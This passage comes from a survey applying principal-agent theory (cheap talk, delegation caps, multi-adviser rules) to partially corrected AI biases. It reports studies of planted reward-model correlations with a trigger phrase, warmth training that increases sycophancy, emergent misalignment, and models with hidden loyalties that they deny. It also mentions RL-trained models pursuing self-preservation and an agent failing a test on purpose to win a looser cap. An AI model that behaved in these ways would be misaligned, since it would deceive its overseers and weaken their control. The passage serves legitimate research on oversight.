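The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but Hahm and colleagues planted the correlation it needs, and they leave open whether that correlation arises in ordinary training. They mention two signs that it might. One group found that reward models trained on judgments of truthfulness can acquire a political slant, and another found that models trained by reinforcement learning pursue goals such as self-preservation more strongly. Hahm and colleagues also trained two models without the planted correlation on comparisons from the model that had it. The biased share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15%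 in the other, so the bias can spread through the data.

Training one trait can also change others that no one deliberately linked to it. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth made models less reliable and more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with users. In an analysis of about 440,000 observations, the effect of warmth training was 3.4 percentage points larger when users stated a belief. A developer who checked only whether the models had become warmer would have missed these changes.

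Training on a harmful task can also affect behaviour on other subjects. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines models that behaved badly on unrelated subjects after being fine-tuned on insecure code, and offers an explanation based on the internal structures that aligned behaviour depends on. The narrow training introduced a fault rather than removing one, as a partial correction would, but the result is still evidence against the assumption that training on one matter leaves the others unchanged.

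### Answers and preferences

In the theory, the agent prefers θ + b and adjusts what it reports or chooses to what the principal does with it. None of these experiments measured such a preference. Barnhart and colleagues measured the probabilities of words, and Chand and colleagues measured which of several sentences a model found more likely. Hahm and colleagues counted answers that contained a keyword or a theme. Even their test for self-preservation gave the model nothing to preserve and scored only what it wrote.

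Paraschou and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not show the direction of a bias. If a model picks a person when the facts do not support any answer, it is wrong whether its choice follows a stereotype or goes against one. The fall in accuracy on physical appearance could therefore come from a larger bias or from more guessing. The difference matters because a principal can correct for a bias whose direction she knows but not for random guessing.

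These measurements matter more for some of the earlier results than for others. If a system's estimates on the second matter are always too high by the same amount, the principal needs to know only whether that amount has changed, and she can find out with an ordinary test before and after training. The results on lost comparisons and coarse reports apply only to a system that adapts its reports to how she uses them. The experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues came closer to testing for such adaptation, but its bias came from the prompt rather than from training.

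To test the theory, researchers could train a model on one estimate and leave the other alone. They would then need to vary how a decision-maker used the second estimate, for example by accepting it in some cases and discounting it in others, and check whether the model's reports changed. They could measure the weight the model puts on each decision with the kind of trade-off described earlier. Running both tests before and after the training would show which of the theory's three effects had occurred.

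The side effects may also be different in much larger models. The four teams modified models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more coherence from their interventions.

### Relying on generalisation

A developer could reply that training normally generalises, and that this usually helps. The gains that Paraschou and colleagues found on attributes missing from their training data support this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give a reason to aim for generalisation deliberately. They point out that contracts between people also leave most cases out and that people fill the gaps using shared norms and institutions, and they propose research on AI that can do something similar. Such a system would reduce b2 even though nobody had measured it.

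The reply is weaker where the biases have different sources. In the calculation with overlapping directions, a correction reduced or increased the second bias depending on the signs, and a developer who has not measured that bias cannot know them. Research on simpler machine-learning systems gives less reason for optimism. Paraschou and colleagues cite a comparison in which improving fairness on one attribute reduced it on others in 57.5% of scenarios on average, and in up to 88.3%.

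Correcting the measured bias can also reduce the unmeasured one only partly. If an agent starts with biases (0.4, 0.4) and the correction reduces the second to 0.3, the principal's loss on the second decision under the best cap falls from 0.075 to 0.054. If she instead relies on interval reports about the second matter alone, the improvement does not help her, because any bias of 1/4 or more rules out credible advice of this kind.

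### Widening the measurement

The other reply is to measure more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the human does not have to include everything in the proxy at once if she can update it. At each point, she needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much value she gains from it per unit of the resource it uses up. If she rewards the attributes with the highest sensitivities, and the robot does not waste resources, small improvements in the proxy also make her better off. She has to change the proxy or stop the robot before the sensitivities become equal.

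In the recommendation example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). When revenue, engagement, diversity and well-being are at (1, 1, 7, 7), the first two have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the last two about 0.07, so rewarding the first two is right. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal, and she should stop.

She can do better if the robot can also hold every attribute outside the proxy constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that she then reaches the best possible state by always rewarding the most and the least sensitive attributes together. Starting from (1, 1, 7, 7), she first rewards revenue and diversity, and the robot moves both to 5. She then rewards engagement and well-being, and the robot moves those to 5 as well. This brings the total to 20, the maximum, compared with 14.1 under the fixed proxy on two attributes.

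Holding the attributes outside the proxy constant is the difficult part, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, because there are many of them and some are unknown. It looks harder still in the language-model experiments, where training on gender changed the answers on physical appearance. A later round on physical appearance might therefore change the answers on gender, so developers who correct biases one at a time would have to retest the earlier ones after each round. Chand and colleagues suggest starting with the biases that overlap least with the others.

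Measuring several matters together avoids the problem of order, but it covers only those developers have thought of, so auditors look for others. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalties, which the models do not admit to when asked. The researchers also built an automated investigator that can use different sets of tools, to compare how much each tool helps. Because they planted the behaviours, they know when the investigator has missed one, which nobody knows with an ordinary model.

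Hahm and colleagues tried a narrower form of detection. Their prepared model gave two kinds of answer, one with higher rewards than the other, and they looked for prompts whose answers fell into two such groups. Of 200 prompts, the test flagged 50 for the prepared model and only 2 for an ordinary one, and the most common pair of words in the flagged prompts was the trigger phrase. The method still had a false positive rate of 56%, too high for practical use. It also depends on the bias dividing the answers into separate groups, so it would miss a bias that shifted every answer slightly in one direction.

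## Acting without knowing which biases remain

In the models of advice and delegation, the principal knows the agent's bias vector, but she probably does not know the bias on a dimension she cannot measure. She may be unsure of its size or direction, and she may be wrong about the bias on the dimension that training was supposed to correct. Her best response depends on which of these problems she faces. Unless stated otherwise, the states in the examples below are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

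### Misplaced trust

The principal loses as much by taking the agent's word on an uncorrected second matter as by giving the agent complete freedom there. As in the one-decision model, both are worse than ignoring the agent once b2 exceeds 0.289.

The principal can also wrongly trust the agent on the matter that developers think they have corrected. Suppose the biases are (0.3, 0.3), and training on the first has failed without anyone noticing. The principal believes the agent about θ1 and ignores it about θ2. She loses 0.09 on the first matter and 0.083 on the second, for a total of 0.173, slightly more than the 0.167 she would lose with no advice. She can reduce this loss by treating any report above 1 as 1, since no state is higher than that. If the bias on the first matter is b, her loss there is then b² − 2b³/3, so with b = 0.3 the total falls to 0.155. Believing the agent about θ1 is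 then worse than ignoring it only if b exceeds about 0.326.

The opposite mistake is asking for the difference θ1 − θ2 when the correction has worked. The table gives her total loss when the bias on each uncorrected matter is 0.3 and she takes every possible report at face value.

| Agent | She believes its report of θ1 | She believes its report of θ1 − θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected, biases (0, 0.3) | 0.083 | 0.127 |
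| Not corrected, biases (0.3, 0.3) | 0.155 | 0.083 |

Asking for the difference is safer, because a mistake about the agent then adds 0.044 to her loss, compared with 0.072 if she asks about θ1. Asking about θ1 gives a lower expected loss only if she thinks the probability that the correction worked is above about 62%.

Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) ask in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* when it is worth delegating to an imperfectly aligned AI system, given uncertainty about its values. In the one-decision model, suppose the principal can only give the agent complete freedom or decide alone, and the correction worked with probability p. Her average loss from giving freedom is (1 − p)b², where b is the bias left by a failed correction, so freedom is the better choice if p is above 1 − 1/(12b²). The chance of success she needs rises steeply with the bias a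 failure would leave: about 7% for a bias of 0.3, 67% for 0.5 and 92% for 1.

She can also trust the adviser partially. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) study a decision-maker whose adviser may be misaligned. Under every optimal rule, she takes the advice at face value if the resulting belief would fall inside a "trust region", and otherwise acts as if her belief were on the region's edge. They also derive how likely alignment must be for the adviser to help her at all. A cap on a delegated decision works in a similar way, since she grants the agent's requests up to a limit and grants only the limit when the agent asks for more.

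### Reports that are credible whatever the size of the bias

For some of the earlier results, the principal needs to know only the direction of the bias. An agent with equal biases on the two matters will report the difference θ1 − θ2 exactly, and an agent with no bias on the first matter will report θ1 exactly, however large the biases are.

If she doesn't know which of these agents she has, she can't rely on either report. If the biases are very large, no other report would work for both agents. The uncorrected agent then cares almost entirely about the sum of her two estimates, and the corrected agent almost entirely about her estimate of θ2. Two messages that leave both agents indifferent must lead to the same estimate of θ2 and the same sum, and therefore the same estimate of θ1.

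A third matter solves the problem, because Chakraborty and Harbaugh's result for agents of several types requires more matters than types. For example, suppose the agent has the same bias on the second and third matters, and either that bias or none on the first. In both cases it will report θ2 − θ3 truthfully, because the principal's estimates of θ2 and θ3 always add up to 1 and her estimate of θ1 stays at 1/2, so the agent gains nothing by lying. Her total loss on the three matters falls from 0.25 to 0.167, and she doesn't need to find out whether the correction worked.

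This comparison requires the two uncorrected biases to be equal, and training might have made them unequal. The general result also requires a short list of possible motives. If the motives are independent of the states, the principal doesn't need to know how likely each one is, since all types report the same way. But if the principal thinks the residual biases could have any proportions, the list is unlimited, so the guarantee no longer applies.

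### A second adviser

With two advisers, the principal can know much less about their biases and still learn from them. Battaglini's method for learning everything from two biased advisers requires knowing the direction of each one's bias. *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk* (Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger, 2019) drops that requirement. In its model, both advisers observe the same state and report simultaneously. Their biases may be arbitrarily large, and the principal knows neither the directions nor the sizes. She can choose only from a limited set of decisions, which restricts how she can respond when the reports conflict.

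Their solution generalises Krishna and Morgan's observation about a single decision. If both advisers want more than the principal does, she can follow the lower of the two reports. An adviser that expects the other to tell the truth can then only push the decision below the truth, which it doesn't want. Meyer and colleagues call the general version the min rule. If both advisers are biased upwards on two decisions in unknown proportions, the principal takes the lower report on each decision.

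Whether this works depends on the shape of the set of possible decisions. If each decision can be anything between 0 and 1, the principal can always choose the lower of the two reports on each decision. If the possible pairs of decisions form a disk, that choice may not be available. When two conflicting reports lie close together on the disk's lower left edge, no point of the disk is below and to the left of both, so the principal cannot deter both advisers at once. Meyer and colleagues turned this into a test of the edge of the set, the local deterrence condition, which is necessary and sufficient for full revelation.

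They also proved that a principal who doesn't know the directions can get full revelation exactly when, for every pair of directions she considers possible, she could get it if she knew that pair. This was not obvious, because without knowing the directions she can't tailor her response to them and needs one that deters every possible adviser from lying. Whenever full revelation is possible, she can achieve it with a rule under which slightly different reports lead to only slightly different decisions, so a small mistake by one adviser does little damage.

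With partial correction, the min rule works whether or not training succeeded, as long as no bias points downwards. If the principal doesn't know the sign of either adviser's bias on a matter, no response to conflicting reports deters both from misreporting. But if one of them has no bias on that matter, she can follow that adviser's report. Two agents corrected on different matters can therefore reveal everything, even if she knows neither the size nor the sign of their remaining biases.

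Two copies of one agent would be much less useful, because they are likely to exaggerate together, and the lower of two exaggerated reports is still too high. A single adviser offers even less protection, because the principal has no second report to compare with the first.

### Menus that guard against the worst case

A principal who can commit to a menu but doesn't know the agent's preferences could choose the menu whose worst possible result is least bad, which economists call the max–min criterion. Frankel (2014) applied it to a principal who delegates several decisions and knows how the states are distributed but not what the agent wants. The best rules he found include rankings, budgets and sequential quotas, all of which link the decisions, as *Prior-Free Delegation* points out.

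Rankings suit this principal because the agent will rank honestly however large its bias is, provided it treats all the matters alike. After a partial correction, she could still have the agent rank only the uncorrected matters and let it decide the others freely.

In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) consider a principal who knows what the agent would choose in each state if unconstrained, but not which permitted option it would pick if she ruled out its favourite. They proved that some menu without gaps is always best for her under the max–min criterion. Suppose she wants 0.4, the agent's favourite is 0.5, and the menu contains only 0.2 and 0.8. The agent might pick 0.8, 0.4 too high. If she fills in the gap, it picks 0.5, only 0.1 too high.

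With several decisions, this ignorance makes restrictions risky. A constrained agent might pick any permitted option that it can reach in a straight line from its favourite without first passing another permitted option. Suppose the biases are (0, 0.3) and the principal caps only the second decision, at 0.7. Whenever the cap binds, the agent might pick any pair whose second decision is 0.7, so in the worst case the first decision is at whichever end of its range is farther from θ1. The cap binds 60% of the time, and the principal's total worst-case loss is 0.404, compared with 0.09 if the agent were completely free. Under this worst-case criterion, any cap on the second decision alone is worse than no cap.

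Alonso and colleagues call a decision "superficially aligned" if the agent shares the principal's aim only when nothing constrains it. They proved that if such decisions sufficiently outnumber the contested ones, the principal's only optimal choice is to leave the agent free on all of them, contested ones included. With squared losses and uniform states, a ratio above twelve to one is enough. A developer who had corrected most of an agent's biases might therefore do better not to restrict the decisions that are still biased, if she had tested the agent only when it was free to choose.

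In their other main example, the agent's ideal pair of decisions θ lies in a disk around zero, and the principal wants the same direction but a shorter distance, λθ. If she knows the agent's preferences and the states are uniformly distributed, she restricts the agent to a smaller disk, with radius λ/(2 − λ). If she knows only which pair the agent likes best in each state, she gives it complete freedom when λ is above 1/2 and none when λ is below 1/2. When she doesn't know the rest of its preferences, a limit on distance might also cause the agent to change direction in ways she can't predict.

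The criterion is very pessimistic because it allows for an agent that responds to a small restriction on one decision by ruining another. An agent whose loss adds up separate squared gaps never does this. One that also cares about the gap between its decisions does a milder version of it, as in the example where a cap of 0.7 on the second decision raised the first principal's loss by 0.018. Alonso and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that learning how an agent makes trade-offs requires observing the same decision problem repeatedly. An operator can run software on the same problem many times under different limits, so she may be able to rule out the worst cases more easily than an employer can.

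Without such tests, some of the linked menus described earlier become risky. When the facts are separate, a rule that requires two decisions to sum to 1 confines the agent to a line. Alonso and colleagues proved that such a thin menu is worse in the worst case than not delegating at all. However, their result on gaps still holds if the principal knows only a range that contains the agent's favourite, as she might for an unmeasured decision.

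The principal in *Prior-Free Delegation*, by contrast, knows the agent's bias but not how likely the states are. If the agent has a constant bias b on one decision, her loss from giving the agent complete freedom is b² under any distribution, while her loss from fixing the decision at 1/2 can be as high as 1/4. Complete freedom therefore has the smaller worst-case loss when b is below 1/2. If she knew that the states were uniform, complete freedom would be better than fixing the decision only when b is below 0.289.

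She can improve on both by randomizing the decision. When the agent's bias is positive, the best rule may give the agent its ideal decision, but only in low states. In higher states, each report leads to a different gamble whose average is below the agent's ideal decision, and in the highest states all reports lead to the same gamble. The randomness discourages exaggeration, as in the gambles described earlier.

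For several decisions, *Prior-Free Delegation* shows that applying this rule to each one separately is best if the parties' losses add up across decisions and a symmetry condition holds. The simplest case that meets the condition is one where each party's ideal is the same function of the state on every decision. This is true of an agent with equal biases but not of a partially corrected one, though a short argument covers that agent too. In the worst case, θ1 might be a constant known to everyone. Any error the principal then adds to the first decision hurts both parties equally, just as added randomness on the second would, so linking the decisions gives her no advantage over the separate rule. This argument fails if she cares less about the first decision than the agent does, the same condition under which deliberate risk on the corrected decision was useful before.

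The three approaches give different advice because they assume different gaps in the principal's knowledge. Frankel's principal can link decisions because she knows how the states are distributed and that the agent treats all decisions alike. A principal facing a new task may not know the distribution, and after partial correction she can no longer rely on the agent treating all decisions alike.

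### The mean and spread of beliefs about a bias

Bergemann and colleagues give the principal a probability distribution over the agent's bias instead of having her guard against the worst case. In their example there is one decision, the state is uniform, and the agent knows its own bias b, which is never negative. The principal's beliefs about b depend on how developers trained the agent. The mean of these beliefs, μ, measures how aligned she expects the agent to be. The variance, s², measures how well she understands it. They call this interpretability, because inspecting and testing a model narrows the range of biases she considers possible. If the agent has complete freedom, her expected loss is μ² + s², so she does better when either μ or s² is smaller.

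Her best menu is a single cap at

1 − √(μ² + s²),

provided that this is at least as high as the largest bias she considers possible. Bergemann and colleagues proved that she can't do better by offering several menus and asking the agent how biased it is. A more biased agent gains more from a looser cap, while she wants to give it a tighter one, and any agent can claim any bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* reaches a similar conclusion for any distribution of preferences, as long as the principal's utility is concave enough.

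Suppose a correction is equally likely to have removed the bias or left it at 0.5. Then μ and s are both 0.25, and the best cap is about 0.65. Her expected loss is 0.054 with this cap, compared with 0.083 if she decides alone and 0.125 if she gives the agent complete freedom. The cap therefore lets her use an agent she would otherwise reject.

Alignment and interpretability are substitutes in choosing the cap, because the cap depends only on μ² + s². An agent whose bias is certainly 0.3 gets a cap of 0.7, and so does one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42. But they are complements in value, so improving one makes improving the other worth more. Halving s from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the principal's loss by 0.010 if μ is 0.2, but by only 0.002 if μ is 0.3. If the agent had complete freedom, halving s would lower her loss by 0.03 in both cases. A better-aligned agent gets a looser cap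 and makes more of the decisions itself, so knowing its bias matters more.

If the average bias is large, more spread around that average can help her. If the bias is certainly 0.4, her loss under the best cap is 0.075. If it is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.55, her loss is 0.070, because the cap limits the worse agent while the better one makes good use of its freedom. This compares two training methods with the same average result, so it does not mean that studying a given agent can hurt her. If she could find out whether the bias was 0.25 or 0.55, her expected loss would fall further, to 0.0625.

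The cap also affects which training method she should choose. Among the methods Bergemann and colleagues consider, those that lower the average bias also make the remaining bias harder to predict. In their numerical example, a designer who plans to give the agent complete freedom picks a method with a mean bias of about 0.31 and a spread s of about 0.11. One who plans to set a cap picks a method with a mean of about 0.28 and a spread of about 0.20.

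Testing the agent's capability before setting the cap may also help. In another of their examples, a more capable agent can pretend to be less capable, but not the reverse. If more capable agents are less biased, the test lets the designer do as well as if she knew each agent's bias. If more capable agents are more biased, the test is useless, because a capable agent can fail it on purpose to get the looser cap meant for weaker agents.

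These examples all have one decision. In a two-decision version of the main example, the principal would need beliefs about the pair (b1, b2), including whether a large bias on one decision makes a large bias on the other more likely. If she caps each decision separately, she can apply the formula to each. For example, suppose she knows that training has removed one of two biases of 0.5, but not which. Two caps of about 0.65 give her a total loss of 0.108, compared with 0.083 if she knew which bias remained. If she kept the fixed sum that suited the uncorrected agent, her loss would be 0.208, as calculated earlier.

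Choosing the best linked menu would be harder. The principal can't set the right weights in a budget without knowing the direction of the bias vector. The proof that one cap is enough also relies on ordering agents from least to most biased. Pairs of biases have no such order, so several menus might do better than one.

The extension is easy when both decisions depend on one fact and the principal requires them to be equal, because only the average of the two biases then matters. Suppose the first bias is zero and the second is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. The average bias is either 0.05 or 0.25, so its mean and spread are half those of the second bias. With the best cap on the shared decision, the principal's total loss is 0.047, compared with 0.057 if she leaves the first decision free and caps only the second.

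Bergemann and colleagues also assume that the principal knows the sign of the bias. She may not know it for an unmeasured decision, but this need not increase her loss. Suppose the bias is either 0.3 or −0.3. She can set a floor at 0.3 and a cap at 0.7. The floor doesn't affect an agent with the positive bias, who never wants less than 0.3, and the cap doesn't affect an agent with the negative bias, who never wants more than 0.7. Her loss is 0.054, the same as if she knew the sign.

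Uncertainty about the sign of the bias can make an adviser more useful. A known bias of 0.3 rules out credible advice on a single decision. But if the two signs are equally likely, the adviser can credibly say "high" or "low", and the principal responds with 0.66 or 0.34. An adviser with the positive bias says "high" whenever the state is above 0.2, and one with the negative bias does so whenever it is above 0.8. The principal's loss falls from 0.083 to 0.058 because she doesn't know which way to discount the report.

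### Whether people use dimensions of agreement

A principal gains from these results only if she can tell which part of a biased report to believe. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested this in the laboratory with a simplified version of Battaglini's two-adviser model. The state was either left or right and either up or down, with all four combinations equally likely. One or two senders saw the state and recommended one of four actions to a receiver, who could ignore the advice. In the basic design, the receiver's best action was only each sender's second choice, so the senders' interests conflicted with the receiver's in every state.

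The payoffs still gave each sender a reason to be honest about one dimension of the state. Suppose the state is left and down. The first sender most wants the action for right and up. But if the second sender has already convinced the receiver that the state is down, the first can only influence whether the receiver believes it is left or right, and it prefers to reveal that it is left. Likewise, once the first sender has revealed left, the second prefers to reveal down. A receiver who learns both dimensions always identifies the state, while one who learns only one dimension would be right half the time and one who guesses would be right a quarter of the time.

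Lai and colleagues ran eight such games, two of them with one sender. Receivers generally identified the state more often with two senders than with one. Behaviour was close to the theory when a sender's interests matched the receiver's on one dimension regardless of what the other sender did. In those games, the first sender told the truth about left and right and randomised about up and down, the second did the reverse, and receivers followed each sender only on the dimension where it was honest. Behaviour was further from the theory when the match depended on what the other sender did.

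When each sender could make a recommendation on only one dimension, receivers almost always followed it, and senders told the truth about that dimension much more often. This suggests asking a partially corrected adviser only about the corrected matter, instead of asking about everything and filtering the answer, though in these games another sender covered the other dimension.

In another game, the experimenters removed one of the four states, so that two messages could together point to a state that did not exist. Full revelation is still possible in theory, but only if the receiver responds to such contradictions in a particular way. Receivers did not respond that way, and senders followed the theory less often.

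In an independent experiment, Vespa and Wilson (2014) used many more states, which they represented as points on circles. Lai and colleagues report that full revelation was possible there too, but senders usually revealed only part of what they knew. They exaggerated, and receivers used various rules of thumb to interpret their messages. Vespa and Wilson suggested that the subjects were reasoning only a few steps ahead, or lumping together situations that called for different responses.

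Neither experiment tested a principal who doesn't know how her advisers are biased. Minozzi and Woon (2015) kept two senders' biases private, but in a one-dimensional setting. Lai and colleagues also built the dimensions of agreement into the payoffs, whereas the principal in Battaglini's model has to work them out from the bias vectors.
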